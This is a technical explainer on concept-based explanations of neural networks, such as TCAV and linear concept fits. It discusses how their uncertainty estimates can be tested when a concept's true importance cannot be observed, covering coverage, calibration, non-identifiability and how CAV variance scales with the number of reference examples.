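# Evaluating uncertainty estimates for concept-based explanations when the model's true behaviour is unknown

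## Concept-based explanations and their uncertainty

A concept-based explanation describes how much a trained model's output depends on something a person can name. The standard example is how much stripes matter to an image classifier's "zebra" class. Older explanation methods assign an importance to each pixel of one image, so anyone who wants a conclusion about zebras in general has to look through many heatmaps and guess. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says it is more useful to ask whether the "human" or the "glass" concept mattered. It adds that a concept can extend over the whole image and need not be an explicit part of the training.

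The *explained model* is the model under study. An analyst gives the method a list of concepts, called the *concept set*, and computes the explanation on a set of inputs, called the *probe dataset*. The result is one number for each concept and class, called an *importance score*. Some methods also report how uncertain that score is, as an interval or a probability. These uncertainty estimates can themselves be wrong. An interval may be far too narrow, or claims given a 90% probability may be true only half the time.

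### From striped photographs to a TCAV score

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), the method on which much of this literature builds. To apply it to the concept of stripes, an analyst first gathers two sets of images. One set holds concept examples, such as photographs of striped objects, which need not come from the model's training data. The other holds *reference examples*, which are images drawn at random, whether or not they show stripes. The concept set is usually small. Thirty pictures from a search engine were enough in some of Kim and colleagues' cases, and Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, give about 50 as the average for a concept in Broden, a widely used collection of labelled images. Reference examples are easy to obtain,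 since any large unlabelled collection supplies them.

The analyst then picks one layer $l$ of the network and runs both sets of images through the model up to that layer. For each input $x$, the layer produces a list of numbers called its activations, written $f_l(x)$. Each image is now a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has units. The analyst trains a linear classifier to separate the striped points from the random ones, which gives a flat boundary between them, called a hyperplane. The *concept activation vector* (CAV) for concept $C$, written $v_C^l$, is perpendicular to this hyperplane and points to the side where the concept examples lie. One simpler method computes the CAV as the average activations of the concept examples minus the average activations of the reference examples.

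The part of the network above layer $l$ turns activations into class outputs. Let $h_{l,k}$ be the function from the layer to the logit of class $k$, the raw class score before the network converts it to a probability. The *sensitivity score* of one input is then

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon\, v_C^l) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l .$$

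The sensitivity score is the rate at which the zebra output changes when this one image's activations move a small step along the stripes direction. It equals the dot product of the gradient and the CAV. Suppose a layer has two units and the CAV is (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient for one zebra photograph is (2, −1), the score is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step toward stripes raises the zebra output. If the gradient for a second photograph is (1, −1), the score is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the same step lowers the output.

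The *TCAV score* turns these single-image numbers into a statement about the class. Let $n_k$ be the number of inputs of class $k$, and $n_k^{+}$ the number of those whose sensitivity score for concept $C$ at layer $l$ is positive. Then

$$\text{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{n_k^{+}}{n_k} .$$

If 80 of 100 zebra photographs have a positive sensitivity score, the TCAV score of stripes for zebra is 0.8. Wenkmann and Garreau interpret a score near 1 as a push toward the class, a score near 0.5 as no consistent effect and a low score as a strong negative effect. But the score can't show how strong an effect is, because it counts only the signs of the sensitivities, so a sensitivity of 0.001 counts as much as one of 10. Kim and colleagues noted that a measure using the sizes was possible. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, add that a sensitivity of exactly zero counts the same as a negative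 one. A concept that has no effect on the class output would therefore score 0, the same as a concept with a negative sensitivity in every image.

Schnoor and colleagues distinguish whether a layer encodes a concept, which the accuracy of the linear classifier measures, from whether the model uses that concept for a prediction, which the sensitivity scores measure. A layer can encode stripes in a form that the classifier easily detects, even if the zebra output barely reacts to them. A high sensitivity score for stripes also does not show how much of the prediction they account for. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) point out in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* that TCAV shows only whether a concept is related to the prediction, and that an analyst may find several mildly related concepts but miss the critical one.

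### Importance as the weight in a linear fit

A second family of methods does without the gradient. It begins with the *concept activation* of each input, a number for how strongly the concept is present there as read from the model's layer, usually the product $a_j(x) = v_j \cdot f_l(x)$ of the layer activations with the CAV of concept $j$. The analyst computes this number for every concept in the concept set and every input in the probe dataset, and then looks for the weights that best reproduce the class output from the concept activations alone:

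$$h_k(x) \approx b_k + \sum_j w_{kj}\, a_j(x) .$$

Here $h_k(x)$ is the logit of class $k$ for input $x$. Ordinary least squares would set the constant $b_k$ and the weights $w_{kj}$ to minimize the squared error over the probe dataset. The weight $w_{kj}$ is the importance score of concept $j$ for class $k$.

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a scene classifier. Its simplest method uses human labels for what is in each picture instead of concept activations, and fits a logistic regression to the model's predictions with a penalty that favours short explanations. For one image that the model classified as a bedroom, the explanation still included 37 concepts, beginning with +4.2 for bed, −1.5 for coffee table and +1.3 for sky. A bed and a coffee table together would add 4.2 − 1.5 = 2.7 points to a picture's score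 for "bedroom". Sky can have a positive weight because the fit measures which concepts go along with a bedroom prediction in the probe images. The paper notes that explanations should ideally be causal.

Other methods in this family differ in where the concept activations come from or in what the fit has to reproduce. *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware* (Piratla, Heo and colleagues, 2023) presents U-ACE, which uses text descriptions of concepts instead of example images. It relies on CLIP, a model that places images and text in one shared space, and carries an error range for each activation into the fit. A 2018 method by Zhou and others, which Yeh and colleagues review, works on the last layer before the logits, where each class has its own weight vector. The method rebuilds that vector as a sum of a few concept vectors with non-negative coefficients and uses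 these coefficients as importance scores.

A TCAV score of 0.8 and a weight of +4.2 are not on the same scale, so Piratla and colleagues had to compare the two families by rank. The two also respond differently to changes in the concept set. Adding "mattress" can move part of the weight of "bed" to "mattress", because both concepts are used together to predict the same output. It does not change the TCAV score of "bed", provided the reference examples stay the same.

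Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a network that first predicts a list of human-specified concepts and then computes its output only from those predictions. The concepts are part of the model's design and a person can edit them, whereas TCAV and the linear fits start from a finished model in which an analyst has to look for the concepts.

### Which number is uncertain

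Wenkmann and Garreau describe a practitioner who gets a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, with the same model and the same concept. The explained model has not changed, and for a given input it returns the same output every time. What changed is the random set of reference examples, and with it the CAV. But "the explanation is uncertain" is too loose a description of this, since there are at least four numbers it could refer to:

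- the concept activation of one input, i.e. whether, and how strongly, stripes are present in this photograph as the layer represents it;
- the direction of the CAV;
- the sensitivity score of one input;
- the importance score for the whole class, whether a TCAV score or a weight.

Errors in earlier items on this list affect the later ones unevenly. In the toy layer above, suppose that a fresh draw of reference examples changes the CAV from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6). The first photograph's sensitivity rises from 0.4 to 1.0 and stays positive, while the second's changes sign, from −0.2 to +0.2. If many zebra photographs resemble the second one, a small error in the CAV's direction causes a large error in the TCAV score. For the same reason, the score can keep changing sharply long after the CAV has largely stabilised.

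There is also a confusion built into the class-level number. Schnoor and colleagues write the quantity behind the TCAV score as a probability,

$$P_{x,\,v}\big(S_{C,k,l}(x, v) > 0\big),$$

where both the input $x$ and the CAV $v$ are random. A value of 0.7 can then describe quite different situations. It may be that 70 of every 100 zebra photographs react positively to stripes, whichever reference examples the analyst happened to draw. Or it may be that all the photographs react positively under 70% of draws and all react negatively under the other 30%. In the first situation every run gives 0.7 and the number is a fact about variety among zebra pictures. In the second a single run gives either 1 or 0, and the 0.7 is pure estimation error. An uncertainty estimate for a TCAV score ought to be close to zero in one of these and very wide in the other.

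### Where the uncertainty comes from

Five sources of uncertainty recur in the literature. One is sampling error in the usual sense, which depends on the examples drawn. The other four are not sampling error in that sense. They are an ambiguous concept, a concept that the layer does not encode, a concept absent from the probe dataset, and the analyst's choice of layer and concept set.

Researchers differ on which examples they treat as random. Wenkmann and Garreau hold the concept examples fixed and vary only the reference examples, on the ground that annotated examples are expensive and random ones are free. Schnoor and colleagues treat both as random. An interval that reflects only new reference examples doesn't show how the result would change with another 50 photographs of stripes. With so few concept examples, that variation could well be the larger source of uncertainty. The inputs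 of the class are also a sample.

Ambiguity can come from a single picture in which the concept is present but hard to see, which Piratla and colleagues call data uncertainty. It can also come from the concept itself. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their closeness to a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, which they connected with the ties and suits a CEO may wear. A CAV learned from pictures of executives partly represents clothing, and adding more pictures of executives would not change that. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) treats such entanglement between concepts as one of three properties that affect CAVs, along with inconsistency between layers and dependence on where the concept appears in the image.

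The procedure produces a CAV even if the layer does not encode the concept. A classifier trained on any two sets of images has a boundary, and the boundary has a normal, so even a random set of images yields a CAV. Kim and colleagues warned of this when they proposed testing scores from repeated runs against 0.5. A layer may also encode a concept only partly. Koh and colleagues tried to predict 112 bird attributes from an ordinary bird classifier using linear probes, which are simple classifiers on a layer's activations. The probes got 9.3% of the attributes wrong on average, compared with 3.1 to 3.4% for networks trained to predict them. In a related finding, Ramaswamy and colleagues describe a "bathroom" prediction explained by toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, each of which was harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. It is hard to see how a model could build an easy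 judgement out of difficult ones. However, their learning test used features from a second network trained on other images, so it measures how hard the concepts are to learn in general and only indirectly what the explained model's layer encodes.

If a concept is missing from the probe dataset, its weight cannot be determined. For example, if no probe image contains stripes and the concept activation is always zero, the product of weight and activation is zero whatever the weight. Rare concepts come close to this. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the images in Pascal, one of the two probe datasets that Ramaswamy and colleagues compared, and in 0.5% of those in the other, ADE20k. For the same model, "dog" ranked among the most important concepts for the class "corn field" with Pascal but not with ADE20k. They also computed CAVs for 32 concepts from each dataset and compared the directions by cosine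 similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was about 0.08, even though the CAVs picked out their concepts reasonably well. Rarity cannot explain all of that difference, since the chosen concepts had a combined base rate above 1%, but the two datasets also contain different kinds of images.

The remaining source of uncertainty is the analyst's choice of layer and concept set. Kim and colleagues found that textures such as stripes influenced the TCAV score in earlier layers, while other concepts showed more strongly near the output. *Explaining Explainability* derives conditions under which CAVs from different layers are inconsistent, so that explanations conflict. The concept set can matter even more. Yeh and colleagues construct an extreme case in which a model takes $m$ independent coin flips and outputs whether the number of heads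 is odd. With all $m$ flips as concepts, an analyst can recover every output, but if any one flip is left out, the rest do no better than guessing. Repeated runs with the same layer and concept set would not reveal this kind of error, and an interval built from such runs does not include it.

### Terms for judging an uncertainty estimate

Checking an uncertainty estimate starts with specifying its *target quantity*, the exact quantity it is meant to describe. For stripes and zebras, this might be the average TCAV score over all possible draws of reference examples, or the score on all zebra photographs rather than the 100 at hand. An interval can be valid for one but not the other. The numbers in the examples below are invented.

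*Coverage* is the share of repeated cases in which an interval contains the target quantity. Suppose the target is a TCAV score of 0.62 and an analyst repeats the analysis 200 times with fresh examples, computing a 95% interval each time. If 176 of the intervals contain 0.62, coverage is 88%, and the intervals are too narrow to be called 95% intervals.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a method assigns a probability of 0.8 to "this concept raises this class output" for each of 50 concept-class pairs, the statement should be true of about 40 of them. If it is true of 30, the method is overconfident at that probability.

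A *reliability diagram* shows calibration at every level of stated probability. The analyst groups the statements by stated probability and plots one point per group, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency of true statements on the vertical axis. For example, if three groups of 50 statements have stated probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and 15, 26 and 36 of the statements turn out true, the points are (0.2, 0.30), (0.5, 0.52) and (0.9, 0.72). Perfect calibration would put all three on the diagonal. Here the middle point is close to the diagonal, the first is above it and the last is below it, which is the usual pattern when stated probabilities are too extreme.

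*Sharpness* is how definite the statements are, whether or not they are correct. Sharp statements give narrow intervals, or probabilities close to 0 and 1. Calibration is a weak requirement without sharpness. Suppose that in 60 of 100 concept-class pairs, the concept raises the output. A method that assigns a probability of 0.6 to every pair is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between them. Another method assigns 0.9 to 60 of the pairs, and the concept raises the output in 54 of these. It assigns 0.15 to the other 40, and the concept raises the output in 6 of these. The second method is just as well calibrated and much sharper.

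The *Brier score* combines the two in one number. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - o_i)^2 .$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a constant answer of 0.5 always scores 0.25. The method that gives 0.6 every time scores 0.24, and the sharper one scores 0.105. If the sharper method rounded its answers to 1 and 0, it would be wrong in 12 cases out of 100, and its score would worsen from 0.105 to 0.12. Checking only the sign of a sensitivity score is a similar kind of rounding, because it treats a barely positive value as a certainty.

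All of these measures except sharpness require the true outcome or the true value of the target quantity. Sharpness depends only on the method's output, and anyone can improve it by narrowing the intervals.

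## Why there is no true value to compare with

A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain for Tuesday can check the forecast against Tuesday's weather, but an importance score has no later outcome to check it against. When a classifier processes a zebra photograph, it returns class outputs, and no later event shows how much of the zebra output was due to stripes.

There is no agreed quantity for a concept's contribution to a model's output, and no way to observe one. "Stripes", for example, is neither a unit of the network nor a setting in the image file, so its contribution can't be read directly from either. This is true even though the analyst has all the model's weights, can run the model as often as she likes and can compute any gradient exactly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) counts this full access as an advantage over other sciences.

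*Trustworthy Machine Learning* gives a circular-sounding reason for the lack of a true value, which is that anyone who had the true explanation would not need a method to produce one. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) adds that true importance scores would have to come from the model that the analyst does not understand, so every evaluation measure rests on assumptions. The circularity argument is weaker than it seems, because a method can be useful even when true values are available, just as a kitchen scale is useful even though a laboratory balance can check it. If the importance of a concept such as stripes were as well defined as weight, an analyst could use a resource-intensive method to measure importance for 200 concept-class pairs and then test the intervals of a less demanding method against the results.

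Three separate problems make it hard to compare a concept-based explanation with a true value. The target quantity may be undefined. It may be defined, but observable only by changing one concept and nothing else. Or the method may estimate a different quantity from the one its user has in mind.

### The quantity is undefined

Take an invented network whose zebra logit is $h = 0.1\,s + 5\,m$, where $s$ is 1 if the animal has stripes, $m$ is 1 if it has an upright mane, and both are otherwise 0. One layer has a unit for each, and the CAV for stripes points exactly along the stripes unit. In the probe dataset, every striped animal has an upright mane and no other animal does. There are at least three ways to say how important stripes are:

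- A small step along the CAV raises the logit at a rate of 0.1 in every zebra photograph, so the TCAV score is 1, the highest possible.
- A linear fit with stripes as its only concept gives a weight of 5.1, because the contribution of the manes goes to the stripes.
- Removing the stripes from a zebra and leaving its mane lowers the logit by 0.1, about 2% of its value.

None of these numbers is wrong or affected by sampling noise, so a correct uncertainty interval around each would have zero width. Even so, a reader would not know whether stripes are decisive or negligible.

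The published definitions are just as varied. Yeh and colleagues list four importance measures: the TCAV score, the causal concept effect, ConceptSHAP and TCAV-ICS. The causal concept effect compares the model's output with the concept present and absent. ConceptSHAP measures how much adding a concept improves a set's ability to recover the model's predictions, averaged over every order in which the concepts could be added. TCAV-ICS accumulates gradients along a path that starts from activations without the concept. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) see this as a general failing of the field. They argue that current methods do not address well-defined problems and that researchers do not evaluate them against targeted criteria of correctness.

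In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) used four methods to estimate the importance of individual input features in one diabetes prediction by a neural network. SHAP gave body mass index a negative importance, and Integrated Gradients gave it a positive one. Even if each estimate had come with a narrow interval that excluded zero, both intervals could have been correct, because the two methods estimate different quantities.

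*The Dead Salmons* offers a way to state what an analyst has to settle first. An interpretability task consists of a distribution $\mu$ of questions about the model, a class $\mathcal{E}$ of admissible explanations, and a measure $D$ of the distance between two answers. If $a(q)$ is the model's answer to question $q$ and $a_e(q)$ the answer that follows from explanation $e$, the best explanation is the one in $\mathcal{E}$ with the smallest expected error

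$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D\big(a(q),\, a_e(q)\big)\big].$$

According to the paper, a network has no single correct explanation, but there is an objectively best one once $\mu$, $\mathcal{E}$ and $D$ are fixed. In the zebra network, 0.1 is the best explanation for questions about removing stripes alone, while 5.1 is best for predicting the logit of ordinary animal photographs from their stripes. An uncertainty estimate can therefore be right or wrong only after someone has chosen $\mu$, $\mathcal{E}$ and $D$, and most users of these methods never make that choice explicitly.

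### The quantity is defined, but nobody can observe it

Suppose that everyone agrees on the causal concept effect. For a concept $C$ and the output $h_k$ of class $k$ it is

$$\text{CaCE} = \mathbb{E}\big[h_k(x) \mid do(C=1)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[h_k(x) \mid do(C=0)\big],$$

where "do" means that someone sets the concept to present or absent, as opposed to picking out images in which it happens to be so. Yeh and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that depends only on an animal's colour. Half of the animals in the dataset are cats and half are dogs, 90% of the cats are white and 90% of the dogs are black. If the model outputs 1 for white and 0 for black, its average output is 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for dogs. The difference of 0.8 is a fact about the dataset. The causal effect of "cat" is zero, and a CAV for "cat" may still show a relation to the output, because in such data it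 lies close to the CAV for colour.

To observe a concept's true effect on a model's output, an analyst needs pairs of pictures that differ only in that concept. A model can process both pictures, whereas nobody in a drug trial can see the same patient both treated and untreated, but the analyst doesn't have the second picture. She can have a generative model draw it, but then that model's errors enter the reference value. She can instead paint over the concept, but Yeh and colleagues warn that this may produce an image unlike anything in the data, and the output then also reflects how the model being explained responds to strange images. "Remove the stripes" is also an incomplete instruction, because a zebra without stripes could be white, black or grey, and the model might respond differently to each.

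Ordinary photographs can't determine each concept's effect, however many there are. When the zebra network's logit is fitted again with both stripes and manes in the concept set, the weights (0.1, 5) reproduce it perfectly on every probe image, but so do (5.1, 0) and any other pair that adds up to 5.1. Statisticians call such a problem *non-identifiable* because several incompatible answers fit the available observations equally well. If the analyst adds a slight preference for small weights, the fit returns about 2.55 for each concept on every fresh draw of probe images. If the target is the effect of changing one concept alone, that number is wrong for both, even though repeated runs agree on it almost perfectly.

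*The Dead Salmons* treats non-identifiability as the deepest cause of unreliable explanations and says that better uncertainty estimates alone do not resolve it. It recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit. A Bayesian method can do something similar by keeping its probabilities spread over all the pairs of weights that add up to 5.1. The data cannot distinguish these pairs, so the width of the spread depends on the prior, which is the set of assumptions about the weights before seeing data. The remedy is to test the model on more varied inputs. For example, a picture of a striped animal without a mane would have a logit of 0.1, and only the pair (0.1, 5) fits that result.

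### The method estimates something else

A quantity can be well defined and easy to observe without being the one the user cares about. *The Dead Salmons* reports a small experiment with BERT, a language model, whose weights were set at random. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations for 300 sentences from film reviews separated positive from negative reviews with better than trivial accuracy, although a random network has learned nothing about sentiment. An interval around that accuracy could exclude chance and correctly show that a classifier can recover sentiment from the activations, but it would not be evidence that the network computes sentiment.

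A more refined uncertainty estimate can be misread in the same way. Schnoor and colleagues derive a version of the TCAV score that, for one input, equals the probability that the underlying sensitivity is positive, under a Gaussian model of the noise. In the zebra network, that probability would correctly be close to 1 for stripes, since the sensitivity is 0.1. But someone who took this to mean that stripes almost certainly matter to the zebra output would be mistaken by most standards, because stripes supply only 2% of the logit and manes supply the rest.

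Users cannot rely on surprise to detect such a mismatch. An unexpected explanation may mean that the method failed or that it exposed a real fault in the model, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* points out that users cannot tell which by visual inspection.

### The method's own limit as the truth

One response is to run the method itself with far more data than anyone would normally use, and treat the result as the value that ordinary runs estimate. A value used this way in place of the unknown truth is called a *stand-in reference*.

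The idea has good theoretical support. Wenkmann and Garreau assume that the CAV approaches a fixed direction as the number $N$ of reference examples grows, and prove that its fluctuations around that direction are then approximately normal, with a variance proportional to $1/N$. The clearest practical case comes from feature importance. In *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) extended LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs for random variations of one input, called perturbations. BayesLIME adds a 95% interval to each coefficient, and BayesSHAP does the same for a variant of SHAP. They computed intervals from 100 perturbations and checked whether these contained the values that the same method gave with 10,000. Over 13 datasets and image classes, the BayesLIME intervals did so in 91.4% to 97.2% of cases, and the BayesSHAP intervals in 87.9% to 98.4%.

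This is a sound test of sampling error, and an interval that fails it deserves little trust. For some purposes the test is also enough. An engineer who only wants to know whether tomorrow's run will reverse today's ranking can use the method's limit as the target. But Slack and colleagues call the reference values "true feature importances", by which they mean the best-fitting linear model under LIME's or SHAP's own weighting of the perturbations. That model may still describe the classifier poorly. They track this with an error term, which converges to the linear model's bias as the number of perturbations grows. The error term is useful, but it measures only failure to reproduce outputs, so it would not reveal a problem with the fit that gave stripes a weight of 5.1, which reproduced every logit exactly.

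The method also has more than one limit, because even unlimited reference examples would not change the layer or the 50 photographs of stripes, and each combination of these choices converges to its own value. Ramaswamy and colleagues got nearly perpendicular CAVs for the same concepts from two probe datasets. Each dataset would have its own limit, and treating a limit as the truth gives no reason to choose one over the other. Rawal and colleagues hold that an evaluation should not share the assumptions of the method it evaluates, but a method's own limit shares all of them.

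A constructed example shows the harm. Suppose the importance score of "cat" for some class converges to 0.30 because the CAV partly points toward white fur, while the effect the user wants to measure is 0. With $N$ examples, the estimate is normally distributed around 0.30 with a standard error of $4/\sqrt{N}$, and the method reports the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

| Examples | Standard error | 95% interval | Intervals containing 0.30 | Intervals containing 0 |
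|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.20 | estimate ± 0.39 | 95% | about 68% |
| 1,600 | 0.10 | estimate ± 0.20 | 95% | about 15% |
| 6,400 | 0.05 | estimate ± 0.10 | 95% | almost none |

At 1,600 examples, the interval reaches 0 only if the estimate falls below 0.196, which is 1.04 standard errors below its average and happens in about 15% of draws. At 6,400, the estimate would have to fall four standard errors below its average. More data therefore narrows the interval around the method's average estimate and makes it less likely to contain the concept's true value of 0. Schnoor and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect in real data on bird attributes.

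Noise can hide the problem. With only 100 examples, the interval would contain 0 in 88% of draws, and an analyst might conclude that her intervals were slightly too narrow. Widening them by the size of the gap, 0.30 on each side, would bring coverage of 0 to about 97.5% at all the sizes in the table. But she doesn't know the effect, so she can't know the size of the gap.

*Sampling error* is the difference between the result of one run and the value the method converges to. A method has a *wrong target* when that value differs from the quantity the user means. Repeating the method measures sampling error but cannot detect a wrong target, because every run has the same target.

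### Scoring an explanation and scoring its uncertainty

Yeh and colleagues divide evaluations of concept-based explanations by whether the true concepts are known. For unknown concepts, they describe masking out the most important ones and measuring the drop in the model's performance, completeness scores, which measure how much of the prediction the concept set can recover, and a synthetic dataset that places objects in different scenes. Their example with known concepts is the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where people labelled concepts such as "skeleton on left" and a symbolic model built from them explained a game-playing agent's decisions. Researchers can know the concepts in this sense without knowing how much the agent's choice depends on each one.

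None of these procedures takes the stated uncertainty as an input. If two methods rank the concepts identically but one reports intervals ten times narrower, the masking test gives them the same result. AXE, the evaluation method that Rawal and colleagues propose, scores an explanation by how well its highest-ranked features predict the model's output, and also makes no use of an error range. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) also deals with the explanation itself. It traces the difficulty of measuring faithfulness for pixel-based methods to the lack of a surrogate, a simpler model that would rebuild the output from the explanation. A linear fit on concepts has a surrogate, but comparing its outputs with the model's would not distinguish (0.1, 5) from (5.1, 0) on the zebra photographs, let alone test an interval around either weight.

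One kind of score can improve while the other gets worse. In the "cat" example, the typical distance (root mean squared error) between the estimate and the intended effect of 0 falls from 0.36 at 400 examples to 0.32 at 1,600 and 0.30 at 6,400, so the explanation improves slightly. Over the same range, its 95% intervals go from containing the intended effect in about two thirds of draws to almost never containing it.

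To test an interval, an analyst needs a reference value on the same scale as the importance score, and neither a ranking nor a drop in accuracy provides one.

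## Repeating the estimate and measuring its variation

An analyst can test part of an uncertainty estimate without knowing the true value. She draws new reference examples, recomputes the CAV and the importance score, and repeats this many times. If the method gives a TCAV score of 0.7 for stripes with a standard error of 0.03, but the scores from 50 draws have a standard deviation of 0.09, then the stated uncertainty is too small by a factor of three, whatever the true importance of stripes.

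Fifty runs are enough to detect an error of that size. For roughly normal scores, a standard deviation computed from 50 runs is uncertain by about 10%, and one from 10 runs by about 24%, so a small mismatch between stated and observed spread could be due to chance. The result also reflects only the variation from what the analyst redraws, which here is the reference examples.

### The t-test against one half

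Kim and colleagues made repetition part of TCAV from the start to guard against meaningless CAVs. They typically trained the CAV 500 times, each time against a different batch of random images, and applied a two-sided t-test to the resulting scores. The test divides the distance between the average score and 0.5 by the standard error of the average. If the ratio is too large to be plausible as chance, the analyst rejects the *null hypothesis* that the true average is 0.5. They also halved the significance threshold to allow for two hypotheses, a standard adjustment called the Bonferroni correction.

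In Kim and colleagues' zebra analysis, the concept "dotted" had a high TCAV score at one layer of the image classifier GoogLeNet. The test removed the CAVs at that layer, and "striped" was always the most important concept among the CAVs that passed. They count this as a success, but they could call the dotted result spurious only because zebras have stripes and not dots, and that fact about the animals doesn't show what the network responds to.

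The null hypothesis is also much narrower than "this concept does not matter to this class". If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of their average over 500 runs is about 0.0045, so an average of 0.52 is more than four standard errors from 0.5 and passes the test. With 10 runs, the same average would fail. A concept with almost no consistent effect can therefore pass if the analyst does enough runs. The test would also discard a concept that strongly raises the output for half of the zebra photographs and strongly lowers it for the other half, because its score is exactly 0.5 even though it affects every picture.

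Passing the test also doesn't give the score an error range. To calculate one, an analyst needs to know how much the score varies from run to run and how that variation depends on the number of reference examples.

### How fast a CAV settles

Wenkmann and Garreau measure the variability of a CAV by the trace of its covariance matrix, which is the sum of the variances of its entries:

$$\text{Var}(v) = \sum_j \text{Var}(v_j) .$$

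In the toy layer with two units and the CAV (0.6, 0.8), if the first entry has variance 0.02 between runs and the second has variance 0.03, the trace of the covariance matrix is 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05. This measure of variability is zero only if every run gives the same vector. It depends on the vector's length as well as its direction. Halving every entry reduces the trace to a quarter of its value without changing the sign of any sensitivity score. When two methods produce CAVs of different lengths, their traces are comparable only after rescaling.

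The simplest CAV, the average concept activation minus the average reference activation, has an exact formula. The concept examples stay fixed, so only the average of the $N$ reference examples varies. The variance of an average of $N$ independent draws is the variance of one draw divided by $N$, which gives

$$\text{Var}(v) = \frac{\text{tr}(\Sigma_z)}{N},$$

where $\Sigma_z$ is the covariance of the reference activations. Ten times as many reference examples reduce the variability to a tenth.

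Logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs the probability that an example shows the concept, has no such formula for its weights. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore study what happens as $N$ grows without limit while the number of concept examples stays fixed. They write $\beta_N$ for the CAV from $N$ reference examples and make four assumptions:

- Reference examples lie on every side of the average concept example in the layer's activation space.
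- The classifier's intercept $\alpha_N$, which sets its baseline probability of "concept", falls at a suitable rate, so that $N e^{\alpha_N}$ approaches a finite constant. The concept examples become a vanishing share of the data, and the baseline has to shrink with them.
- The CAV converges to a fixed vector $\beta_\infty$.
- Extreme activations are rare. Any layer with bounded activations satisfies this condition.

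Under these assumptions they prove that

$$\sqrt{N}\,(\beta_N - \beta_\infty) \xrightarrow{D} \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma),$$

so that for large $N$ the run-to-run deviations are approximately normal with covariance $\Sigma/N$. The step from this statement to the actual variance needs one more technical condition, which prevents rare, extreme CAVs from dominating it. They prove a similar result for classifiers with hinge loss, the default in the TCAV software, and an upper bound proportional to $1/N$ for a method that represents concepts by curved regions.

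Wenkmann and Garreau's analysis depends heavily on the third assumption, that the CAV converges. They call it central, and they check their assumptions empirically.

The same rate applies to the sensitivity score of a single input, because the score is the dot product of the CAV with a gradient that does not change between runs. If $g$ is that gradient, the variance of the score is approximately

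$$\frac{g^\top \Sigma\, g}{N} .$$

In the toy layer, the first zebra photograph had the gradient (2, −1) and a sensitivity of 0.4. If the two CAV entries vary independently with variances 0.02 and 0.03, the sensitivity has a variance of 4 × 0.02 + 1 × 0.03 = 0.11. Its standard deviation is then 0.33, so 0.4 is hard to distinguish from zero. With ten times as many reference examples, the standard deviation falls to about 0.10, and 0.4 is almost four standard deviations from zero.

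A formula like this lets an analyst state an uncertainty after a single run, by estimating the covariance from the activations she already has. Repeated runs can then check it. But they check it only for the reference examples. For the difference of averages, Schnoor and colleagues derive the covariance when both sets are random:

$$\text{Cov}(v) = \frac{1}{n_1}\Sigma_1 + \frac{1}{n_2}\Sigma_2 ,$$

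with $n_1$ reference examples and $n_2$ concept examples. As $n_1$ grows, the first term vanishes and the second remains. Suppose the two kinds of activation are equally variable and the analyst has 50 photographs of stripes. With 300 reference examples, fresh draws of references reveal one seventh of the total variance, so the resulting standard error is too small by a factor of about 2.6. With 5,000 it is too small by a factor of about 10. Adding reference examples makes the runs agree better and the stated error less honest, if a reader takes it to cover the choice of striped photographs. Wenkmann and Garreau also varied the size of the concept set and found that larger sets generally made CAVs and sensitivity scores more stable.

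### What repeated runs showed

Wenkmann and Garreau varied $N$ from 10 to 300. At each value they computed 50 CAVs, drawing the reference examples with replacement from pools ranging from 1,000 images to 50,000 texts, and measured how much the 50 results varied. They repeated this procedure 10 times. The image models included ResNet-50, a standard classifier, with the concepts striped, zigzagged and dotted. For tabular data they trained a small network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, with "male" and "female" as concepts. The text models were a BERT sentiment classifier and SmolLM2, a small language model. The multimodal models, which process images together with text, were CLIP and LLaVA-1.5.

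They report that CAV variability fell approximately as $1/N$ in all of these settings, while the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant in most of them. The curves they fitted, of the form $a/N + b$, do not match these patterns exactly. If variability were proportional to $1/N$, $b$ would be zero and variability would fall by a factor of 30 between $N = 10$ and $N = 300$. The fitted curves for one layer of ResNet-50 give the following values.

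| CAV method | CAV variability, N = 10 | CAV variability, N = 300 | TCAV score variance, N = 10 | TCAV score variance, N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.0053 | 0.0015 |
| Hinge loss | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.0048 | 0.0031 |
| Difference of averages | 0.73 | 0.035 | 0.0046 | 0.0005 |

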